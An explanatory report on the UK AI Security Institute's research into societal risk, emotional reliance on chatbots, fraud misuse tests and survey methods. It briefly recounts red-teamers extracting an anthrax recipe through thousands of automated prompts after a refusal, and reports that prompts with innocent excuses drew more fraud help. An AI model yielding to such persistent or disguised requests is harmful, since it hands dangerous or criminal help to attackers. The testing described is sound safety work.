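# Research on societal resilience and emotional reliance at the UK AI Security Institute

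## What the institute is and what it means by societal risk

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It is best known for testing AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies let its staff examine new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before public release. AISI also studies what happens after release, when people and institutions start to depend on AI. Its researchers have looked, for example, at adults who turn to chatbots for comfort and at software that can move money on a user's behalf.

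### A laboratory without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, Sunak recalled a 2023 Downing Street meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that AI's abilities were accelerating. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

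The AI Security Institute is large for an organisation of its kind. It reports funding of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has access to over £15 million for research grants. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star.

For most of its life AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham abolished that department in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister, as Ball reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet on the reorganisation, the government said that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.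 By October the minister for AI was reporting to Parliament on the institute's work from there: Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, wrote that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. So the Cabinet Office is AISI's department as of December 2026, although the institute's website has been slow to catch up. At the end of November the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still had a footer placing the institute in the abolished department. (Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are its directors.)

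AISI is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and it depends on the goodwill of the firms it tests. That goodwill looked fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). They added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when the institute's assessment of a model differs from their own.

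Some of this may change. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models. Smith is a critic of the clause and describes its widest possible scope. A few weeks after the proposal, the committee was still listing the missing powers.

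### Risk inside a model and risk from its use

In May 2026 four of AISI's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe, according to The Star. Colleagues had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. The institute reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them.

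A chatbot that will tell anyone how to get into a neighbour's email account poses a more everyday risk than one that helps with anthrax, but the two risks are of the same type because both come from what the model can do. A few testers with access to the model have a fair chance of finding such a risk before release, and it exists however many people use the model.

An AI assistant that answers tax questions for small businesses might get one answer in a hundred wrong, which may be no worse than a human bookkeeper. But different bookkeepers make different mistakes, while an assistant that has a VAT rule wrong will tend to give the same wrong answer to every business that asks about it. If fifty thousand firms rely on the assistant, the tax authority could have thousands of near-identical errors to correct, and many of the firms may no longer employ anyone who would have noticed them. The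 risk comes from how many firms rely on the assistant and how little they check its answers, and testing the model on its own would reveal neither.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "societal risk" to mean, roughly, harm that depends on how people and organisations use AI as well as on what a model can do. Most of the research areas AISI gives as examples of its work concern models and their safeguards, but two are more directly about people and institutions. Human Influence covers how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy, and Societal Resilience covers how to prepare society as AI spreads through critical sectors. "Societal resilience" is both the name of an AISI team and a term for the ability of people, organisations and essential services to absorb the failures and harms that come with widely used AI.

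Research on use needs different methods. AISI's staff have to survey people, run experiments on them, study what they write online, or count the tools that software developers publish. Much of this work doesn't need a company's permission. AISI can survey the British public without OpenAI's agreement, for example. But the company that runs a chatbot has the fullest records of what users type into it, and AISI, which has no legal powers, can only ask for them.

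### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first broad public account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers two years of work on more than 30 AI systems released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI had previously shared its results mostly within government and with AI companies, according to the accompanying blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI plans to publish regular editions of the report.

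Most of the report covers capabilities in areas such as chemistry, biology and hacking, and the safeguards meant to contain them. The sixth chapter covers societal impacts and contains most of what AISI has made public on emotional reliance and on the use of AI in high-stakes work. It also covers political persuasion, which AISI treats elsewhere in the report as a model capability, so the two types of risk overlap.

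The report summarizes separate studies. It presents aggregated results, does not compare named models or developers, and warns against reading the trends as a forecast. It is also a selection, since AISI keeps a lot of its research private. Readers cannot tell from the published findings how much else the institute has studied or what it found.

The report's age also matters. In the report, AISI estimated that by mid-2025 models could succeed half the time at hacking tasks that would take a human expert a little over an hour. By May 2026, its testers had seen models complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would usually take a skilled person 20 hours. The societal findings are also more dated than they look, because they describe how people used the AI products of 2025 or earlier, and both the products and people's habits have changed since.

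### Companions, assistants and agents

An AI companion is a chatbot product designed to act as a friend or partner. One example is CharacterAI, an app where users talk to invented characters. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a product for a wide range of tasks, including writing, coding and looking things up. Both terms describe the product rather than how people use it. Someone going through a divorce may confide in ChatGPT every night without installing a companion app, and a study that counted only companion apps would miss that person.

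Emotional reliance means regularly turning to an AI system for support, company or comfort. The term applies whether or not the habit does any harm. A widower who enjoys an evening chat with an AI companion and sleeps better for it is emotionally reliant in this sense. AISI's researchers also use a narrower term, "emotional dependence", for cases where a person keeps wanting the AI and going back to it without matching enjoyment or benefit. Many people could be reliant and few of them dependent, so evidence of reliance is not evidence of dependence.

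Overreliance, which concerns judgement more than feeling, means depending on AI outputs more than their reliability justifies, so that errors go unnoticed or work stops when the system fails. Whether someone is overreliant therefore depends partly on the tool. It may not be sensible to accept a chatbot's summary of a contract without checking it, as one would a calculator's answer. A good tool can also make overreliance worse over time, because people who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them.

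A systemic failure is one that spreads from one person, firm or system to many because they are connected or share a weakness. The tax assistant is a case of shared weakness, because the fifty thousand firms could all make the same mistake on the same day without having any dealings with each other. An example of connection is a large firm whose payment software breaks down, leaving its suppliers unpaid and some of them unable to pay their own suppliers.

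An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step actions through software tools. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding what the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use outside tools or break a task into parts. If someone asks how to move savings to a better account, a chatbot explains the steps, while an agent with the right access logs in and moves the money. This matters for societal risk because an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release issued jointly by the Cabinet Office and AISI, the government warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

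### How to read the numbers

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to an AI companion every day are lonelier than people who do not. The survey alone cannot show whether the app made them lonely, whether they installed it because they were already lonely, or whether a bereavement led to both.

A randomised controlled trial can test whether an AI companion affects the people who use it. Researchers recruit a group of people and randomly choose who gets the companion, and the rest form the control group. Because the split is random, lonely and bereaved people should end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the companion is the likely cause. In practice, the control group often gets something else, such as a blander version of the same chatbot, and the result then describes the difference between the two versions. The meaning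 of a result therefore depends on what the control group did. A trial also covers only the people who took part and the weeks the researchers followed them.

The main worry with a survey is who answered it. For a census-representative sample, researchers recruit people to match the population on chosen traits, such as age, sex and ethnicity. This prevents a survey from consisting mostly of young men, for example, but it does not make the sample typical in every respect. People who fill in online surveys for money may well use more technology than others of the same age and sex, which would be a problem for research on chatbots.

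Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. AI Security Institute staff found that models completed 9% of beginner-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, a rise of 41 percentage points, or more than fivefold. These two descriptions can leave very different impressions when the starting figure is small. For example, a rise of one percentage point from 1% to 2% is also a doubling.

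Any figure from a sample would have been slightly different if other people had been sampled. A confidence interval is a range that expresses this uncertainty. Researchers usually calculate it so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a simple random sample of 2,000 people and a result near one third, the interval extends about two percentage points either side of the result. It accounts only for chance differences in who is sampled, so a badly worded question or an unusual group of volunteers can put the true value well outside it.

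Odds ratios are the hardest of these measures to read correctly. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In one biology study, the AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

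The practical meaning of an odds ratio of 4.7 depends on how common success was in the internet-only group, and it usually doesn't mean that AI users were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which is a probability of 54%. The AI users would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, a gain of 34 percentage points. The same calculation with the ends of the confidence interval gives 41% and 66%. If only 2% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give the AI users a success rate of about 9%, a gain of seven points.

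## How societal research continued after the 2025 turn to security

The AI Security Institute has studied how AI affects people since its first months. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and critics feared that its other work on social harm would suffer too. Most of that work continued, and by July the institute had a new team for part of it.

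### Societal impacts before the renaming

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), named societal impacts as one of four areas for early testing, alongside help for attackers, weak safeguards and loss of human control. The societal impacts it listed were psychological effects, manipulation, privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. DSIT expected to study some of these after a model's release, from usage data and incident reports. The plan covered security as well as safety from the start.

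Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, announced in the progress report *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the societal work. The first societal experiments the institute published, in February 2024, were about bias. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes one in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend careers to them. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers to test for a bias that could plausibly cost the user money. They also tested image generators and found that newer ones made better pictures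 but still stereotyped people.

The same document shows that AISI already planned to shift the focus of its societal tests from bias to psychological effects and what people come to know and believe. AISI's blog index lists no study of bias in the year between that document and the renaming.

Research on emotional ties to AI started in 2024. That March, the institute and the polling company Deltapoll asked 1,583 UK adults how human-like a chatbot should be. The institute published the results in September in *Should AI systems behave like people?*. About 61% objected to chatbots expressing joy or loneliness. Respondents also opposed relationships with AI by 65% to 17%, even if these might ease loneliness. The survey measured opinions about chatbots, not how people used them, and about a third of respondents had never used one.

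The phrase "societal resilience" also predates the institute's new name. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth argued that many risks would come from where and how people deployed a model, so the institute should ask "whether society is resilient" as well as whether models had dangerous abilities. The government announced a programme on societal resilience at a summit in Seoul the same week, and research grants followed.

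### What ministers dropped and added

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle used the present tense about its scientists: "They are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination." Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

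These versions don't quite agree, because an institute that had never worked on bias would have had nothing to drop. The career-advice experiment shows that it had worked on bias. At the 2023 launch the government had promised to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*. The experiment only makes sense to someone who has already decided that career advice should not depend on what a teenager's parents do for a living. That weakens any reply from Kyle that measuring a gap in the advice is different from deciding what counts as bias. His "always" is historically inaccurate, even if the bias work had tapered off by the time he said it.

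The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes that threaten British citizens, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and to work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

Neither the UK government's press release nor Kyle's statements mention psychological effects, chatbot companions or overreliance. Ministers did not cut research on these topics, but their only promise to keep it was Kyle's general assurance in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

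A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed quick action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. The critic warned that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute might now go unaddressed. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute focused instead on the partnership with defence scientists, arguing that advanced models have security weaknesses that make them risky in military use. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact also objected. UKTN included copyright among the subjects dropped, but neither Kyle nor the press release mentioned it.

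The government said that others were dealing with bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) named two efforts in DSIT: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. This answers the complaint that the government had abandoned the subject, but a narrower problem remains. The institute can examine models before their public release, and Kyle did not say that either of the other efforts would do so.

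### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than three months after the renaming, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed Societal Resilience and Human Influence among six risk domains. The other four were cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that can do harm as well as good.

AISI called Societal Resilience "a new research activity for 2025". It planned to find out how businesses, organisations and individuals were using AI, partly from large datasets and partly from interviews, case studies and observation in the field. It would concentrate on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it. A benefits claimant whose case passes through an AI system would be an example. The large-scale risks that AISI meant to model included:

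- widespread overreliance on AI
- AI agents interacting in ways that destabilise markets or communications
- unreliable outputs that endanger people's health or security
- economic damage from changes in the labour market
- AI embedded in the core systems of critical infrastructure
- the mass spread of AI-generated content

Emotional reliance is missing from this list because AISI had put it under Human Influence. Researchers in that area mainly ran laboratory studies of how AI affects individuals. They looked at deliberate persuasion and deception, influence too subtle for users to notice, and "para-social relationships", the one-sided emotional bonds people form with AI systems or fictional characters. AISI said it worried that these bonds leave people open to manipulation. It planned to measure the effects of relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as if it wants a bond with the user. It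 also planned to find out whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

The agenda's example of Human Influence research is a game in which a detective chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can play either role. AISI justified the game partly on security grounds, since a model that can read people's intentions and mislead them has some of the skills it would need to escape human control.

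AISI described its test for choosing risks in two ways in the same document. In one passage it favoured risks that could either cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and in another it required both. The difference matters for emotional reliance. If a chatbot made a million people sleep badly and see less of their friends, that might well count as widespread harm, but few people would call it a threat to national security. AISI either used the looser test or regarded the manipulation of lonely people as a security problem in its own right. Its other criteria were whether the most advanced AI makes a risk worse and whether a government body is best placed to deliver the solution.

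### The Societal Resilience team

AISI introduced its new team on 24 July 2025. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the Societal Resilience team "has been set up" to monitor how people deploy advanced AI and to give the government evidence-based assessments of the risks. It started with four priorities:

- critical overreliance, where people depend on AI for decisions about energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications and a fault could cause accidents or widespread failures
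- emotional dependence, where human-like systems such as AI companions leave users, particularly young and vulnerable ones, open to manipulation or unhealthy attachment
- fraud and crime, where AI makes scams more convincing and lets criminals run more of them
- financial instability, where AI agents that trade or make connected decisions could set off a crash or leave markets short of cash

The team picks risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it believes it can track and reduce. National security is not one of the criteria. Whether the team could track and reduce a risk probably shaped the list as much as severity did. A slow loss of trust in the news could do more damage than romance scams, but it would be much harder to measure and harder still to reverse. Since the May agenda, the team had moved AI's effects on jobs and on the information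 people see down to a wider set of risks it was "interested in monitoring", which also included AI's use in schools, healthcare and the courts.

AISI set out four steps: map where people use AI, measure who is vulnerable, build systems to monitor changes, and test remedies. Mapping includes uses that an employer has not approved or a developer did not foresee. Measuring includes studying how harm to individuals could build into a wider crisis. For AI companions, the four steps might mean finding out who uses them, identifying which users come to harm, checking whether that group is growing, and testing whether a reminder to take a break helps.

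In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studies societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects. This further limit suits research on AI agents, which can do more damage as they become more capable. It suits research on emotional reliance less well, because people can evidently grow attached to very weak software. AISI's post on the 2024 survey mentions the Eliza effect, the tendency to feel a personal connection with any system that produces natural language, which is named after a 1960s chatbot. A better model may strengthen the attachment, but so may a product decision to give an ordinary model a name, a face and a flirtatious manner.

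### The fraud and crime priority

The work of the criminal misuse team that Kyle announced in February soon overlapped with the societal work. Criminal Misuse and Societal Resilience were separate domains in May, but by July fraud and crime was one of the Societal Resilience team's priorities. AISI's website also lists its post on criminal misuse, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, under Societal Resilience. The post describes plans to model the stages of a crime at which AI helps most, test models at those stages, and search anonymised usage data for signs of misuse. AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work.

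In the institute's earlier crime tests, researchers asked a model a single question, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors, and recorded whether it complied. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) made the test more realistic in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They wrote sequences of 12 prompts for each of three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get money or information out of staff. Each sequence followed the crime through six stages, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Half the sequences stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other half hid it behind an excuse such as preparing a talk on security.

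The researchers ran just over 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models. Another model graded each answer from one to six on how ready it was for a criminal to use and on how much it improved on an ordinary web search. Police and policy experts helped write both grading scales.

Most of the answers would have been little use to a fraudster. On readiness for use, 88.5% scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave generic information. Only 5.6% scored four or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. That share was 22.5% among "uncensored" models, those retrained to remove their safeguards. Prompts with an innocent excuse got more help than openly criminal ones. Bigger and newer models were not consistently more helpful, and AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that a model's safeguards determine the risk more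 than its capability does.

That conclusion holds for the text models the researchers tested, but the study may understate the danger now. Mai and colleagues fixed their questions in advance, whereas a real fraudster would adapt each question to the last answer. The study also left out cloned voices and fake video. In Munich, Kyle had cited a $25 million theft in which the attackers impersonated bank officials on a live video call. The top two grades were for building tools that carry out tasks, which the researchers considered beyond the models of the time, but AI agents have improved a lot since then.

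### What carried over, and who ran the emotional studies

AISI's older work on societal impacts continued after the turn to security, mostly under the heading Human Influence. AISI files its 2024 survey of attitudes under that heading, along with its 2025 studies of political persuasion and of voters who use chatbots, though it may have added the heading to the older post later. There is no sign that the Societal Resilience team existed before the turn, although the idea dated from 2024. AISI has not given the month in which it set the team up, so the decision could have come before or after the renaming. The criminal misuse team was also new, and research on bias ended.

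There was also continuity in the people involved. Summerfield, who is still a research director according to AISI's *About* page, co-authored the fraud paper, as did Andrew Strait. Strait previously worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, where MIT Sloan Management Review's *Andrew Strait* lists him as an associate director. DSIT had wanted AISI's societal testing to build on the work of outside bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute.

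The emotional trials most likely belonged to Human Influence, because AISI listed the studies of relationship-seeking AI and personal advice under that group in May 2025. But emotional dependence became a Societal Resilience priority in July, and the two groups may have shared the subject. Undated job adverts also mention a "Societal Impacts team". AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert describes a team that runs large human studies and randomised trials of how AI influences people, which sounds like Human Influence. Another AISI advert describes a team of the same name that studies risks from the deployment of advanced AI, which sounds like Societal Resilience. AISI may have merged the two groups, or the name may cover both. AIDAQ's conference biography *Konstantin Sietzy* describes Sietzy, a deputy director, as leading a "Research Unit 1" that tests models and develops remedies for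 their societal impacts, but it does not list the unit's teams.

The work continued in 2026. In March, AISI (2026) labelled a study of the tools that AI agents use as Societal Resilience work, and in June it published a Human Influence test of whether chatbots say they are AI when users ask. The pace may have slowed since then. AISI's index shows no new post on societal effects between that test and late October, but many on hacking, biology and misbehaving agents. However, blog posts are a poor measure of research in progress, and the institute's website still lists both areas.

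### Why the societal work continued

Some of the evidence suggests that AISI kept societal research by treating it as security research. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, similarly reads the new name as a sign of its focus on larger-scale risks and on resilience to them. Fraud, financial crashes, failures of critical infrastructure and a game about deception fit that description easily, but a trial of whether AI's relationship advice leaves people better off does not. In the July post, AISI also raised concerns about chatbots that had encouraged young people to harm themselves and schools where AI was undermining learning, without presenting either as a matter of national security.

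AISI says it chooses risks by their severity. This may explain why it kept studying emotional reliance, but it does not explain why work on bias ended. An AI careers adviser with millions of users would also do widespread harm if it steered poorer teenagers away from well-paid jobs. AISI's decision to limit its research to effects that grow with AI capability is a better explanation, because its researchers had found that stereotyping persisted as image generators improved but had not found that it got worse. However, AISI published that limit ten months after ministers had ruled bias out, and there is no evidence that anyone applied it at the time.

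The documents most directly support the view that the government narrowed the work. Psychological effects, manipulation and threats to democracy were on DSIT's list in 2023 and were still on the institute's programme in 2025. Bias and discrimination had been dropped, and neither of the agenda's two societal passages mentions them. Later in 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interprets the appointment as cementing the focus on national security. The institute still published its findings on persuasion and emotional reliance that December, while Beaumont was in charge.

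It remains unclear why ministers excluded bias and left the rest of the societal research alone. Kyle's letter to Onwurah justifies the change by what the public would expect of such an institute, but cites no evidence of those expectations. The institute had turned towards psychological effects a year earlier, so ministers may simply have ruled out work that its scientists had already left. Kyle's remark in Munich that the institute's staff "are not politicians" suggests that ministers may also have wanted to keep it out of political arguments about speech and discrimination.

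## The survey: how many people in the UK use AI for emotional support

In the spring of 2025, researchers asked 2,028 UK adults how often they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. They found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The AI Security Institute published these figures that December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and they are its main evidence on how common emotional reliance is. The 33% figure is probably too high for the UK as a whole, and it is weak evidence of how many people rely on AI in any strong sense.

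### What people were agreeing to

The figures come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants reported how often they had used AI for "companionship, emotional support or social interaction" on a seven-point scale from "Every day" to "Never". Anyone who chose an answer other than "Never" counted as a user. The 33% therefore includes both someone who once told ChatGPT about a problem at work and someone who talks to an AI partner every night. Whether or not the 8% includes the daily users, well over half of the 33% used AI in this way less than once a week. If emotional reliance means regular use, the 8% is the better measure.

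The question also combines three activities, of which "social interaction" is the vaguest. Someone who jokes with a voice assistant while cooking could reasonably answer yes, but someone who asks ChatGPT how to word a difficult message to a sister might think of it as help with writing and answer no. The wording could therefore make the figure too high or too low.

Kirk and colleagues then asked whether people had used general-purpose assistants, dedicated AI companions, chatbots inside apps or games, or voice assistants. People could pick more than one. Of the roughly 670 people who reported any emotional use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used dedicated companions, or about 22% and less than 2% of the whole sample. A survey limited to companion apps would have missed nearly everyone who reported emotional use. However, only about 33 people had used companions, which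 is too few to say much about companion users as a group.

Younger people were more likely to use AI in this way. Each extra year of age was associated with an odds ratio of 0.98, which compounds to about 0.45 over 40 years, so the odds fall by more than half. For illustration, if 45% of 25-year-olds used AI for emotional purposes, about 27% of 65-year-olds would.

Heavy use of AI in general was much more strongly linked with emotional use, with an odds ratio of about 11, equivalent to the difference between 10% and 55%. Part of this link is trivial, because people who never use chatbots cannot use them for emotional support. But it matters for the headline figure, because a sample with too many heavy AI users will also contain too many people who use AI for emotional support.

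### An entry questionnaire for a trial

The sample probably contained too many people who already used AI, because all 2,028 participants were signing up for a four-week trial of talking to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The questionnaire recorded their habits before the trial started. Kirk and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered £12 an hour plus a bonus for each completed week. All were UK citizens aged 18 or over, and the sample matched the census on age, gender and race. The researchers also screened out people who failed attention or engagement checks before the trial.

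People who find chatbots creepy have an obvious reason not to join a trial that involves talking to one for a month. Matching on age, gender and race does not fix this, because the 60-year-old women who volunteer are then used to represent those who never would. Some effects could work the other way. People may be embarrassed to admit that they confide in a machine, or may already have a favourite chatbot and no interest in a researcher's. On balance, though, the trial probably attracted people who were comfortable with AI.

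This is a bigger problem when the answers are used to estimate figures for the whole country than it is for the trial itself, which compares randomly assigned groups. Kirk and colleagues needed the questionnaire mainly as a starting point for that comparison.

Only one source of uncertainty, sampling error, is easy to calculate. The usual margin for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For 33% of 2,028 people, the margin is about 2 percentage points either way, or a range of 31% to 35%. For 4%, it is just under 1 point, or a range of roughly 3% to 5%. This margin is much larger relative to the estimate, which represents only about 80 people.

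The margin of error doesn't account for who volunteered or how the researchers phrased the question. If 25% of UK adults had used AI for emotional purposes, and they were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to join the trial, they would make up 33% of the sample. If they were twice as likely to join, a true figure of about 20% would produce the same result. Recruiting 20,000 people instead of 2,028 would shrink the margin of error to well under 1 point but would not reduce this bias.

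The AI Security Institute's own report states the figure a little loosely. The chapter on societal impacts gives 33%, but the executive summary says "over a third of UK citizens". A third of the 2,028 participants is 676, so the summary is literally true only if the count behind the 33% was 677, 678 or 679. This hardly matters next to a margin of 2 points. More importantly, the summary omits the time limit of a year and generalises from the participants to UK citizens without mentioning how the researchers recruited the participants.

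### How unusual are people on Prolific?

A later survey gives some idea of the size of the problem. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for the Oxford Internet Institute. They also used Prolific, and matched their sample to the population on age, gender and region. AISI supported the work, so the survey isn't fully independent of it. Of the respondents, 92.7% had used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Enock and Margetts compare this with 40% in the 2025 wave of a UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and 58% in a 2026 UK study by Ipsos for the BBC. They conclude that their overall rates of use are unlikely to represent the UK population.

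The gap in regular use is also large. About 68% of the full Oxford sample used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study. AISI's participants came from the same website and had also agreed to a month of chatbot conversations, so their habits were probably unusual too.

The 40% is also a rough check on AISI's 33%. If both were right for the whole country, more than four in five of the people who had ever used a language model would have used one for emotional purposes within a year, which is hard to believe. Even with the later figure of 58%, the share would be more than half. AISI's question included voice assistants, which some people may not think of as language models, and public surveys may miss people who don't recognise the AI they use. These differences could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not most of it.

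### "Ever used", "use weekly" and "rely on"

In the Oxford survey, Enock and Margetts found that 31% of regular users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. This figure is close to AISI's 33% only by coincidence. It leaves out everyone who uses chatbots less than once a week, and it counts only people who said they sought support "very often" (12%) or "occasionally" (19%). Another 24% did so "very rarely".

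Rough adjustments can account for both differences. Counting everyone who did not answer "never", as AISI's survey does, raises the Oxford figure from 31% to 55% of regular users, or about 37% of the whole sample. With the stricter threshold, the 31% of regular users is about 21% of the whole sample. If regular users make up 35% of UK adults, as Ipsos found, 31% of them would be about 11% of adults. That last number assumes that regular users on Prolific behave like regular users elsewhere, and it omits anyone who uses a chatbot less than weekly but does so for comfort. It is a guess, but it shows how much the estimate can vary without any change in people's behaviour.

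Surveys that ask about reliance or attachment get much lower figures. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), a blog post from the Bennett School in Cambridge, describes a survey of 750 people in the UK in which nearly one in 20 reported relying on AI for emotional support. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, but the post does not explain the recruitment method or what "relying" meant to respondents. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026) describes a newer survey of people in the US and the UK, which it attributes to the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli. Nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 reported some experience with chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and that was the highest rate of any age group.

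| Survey | Who the percentage covers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults joining an AI trial | Any companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | The same | The same, daily | 4% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use chatbots at least weekly | Personal and emotional support, however rarely | 55% |
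| Enock and Margetts | The same | The same, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Enock and Margetts | All UK adults in the sample | Ever having used an AI companion | 20% |
| Bennett School | People in the UK | Relying on AI for emotional support | Nearly 5% |
| Axios | People aged 25 to 34 in the US and UK | Feeling a bond or attachment | Under 10% |

The low figures in the table may be no more accurate than the high ones. A woman who asked a chatbot for comfort twice after a miscarriage has used AI for emotional support, but would probably not say that she relies on it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might also deny relying on it, because saying so would feel like admitting weakness. "Ever used" is the more useful measure for estimating how many people a badly designed chatbot could affect, but it is far too broad for estimating how many would struggle if the chatbot disappeared.

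Results in the Cambridge survey also vary widely by behaviour. The Bennett School reports that about one in five people had at least once taken relationship or dating advice from a chatbot over that of a therapist or trusted friend, but only one in 50, or about 15 of the 750 respondents, had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. In the Oxford survey, 38% of people trusted language models at least somewhat on personal relationships, while about 90% trusted friends and family.

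### Why the companion figures disagree

Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of their whole sample had used an AI companion, such as Replika or Character AI. The equivalent figure from AISI's survey is under 2%, and sampling error cannot explain a gap that large.

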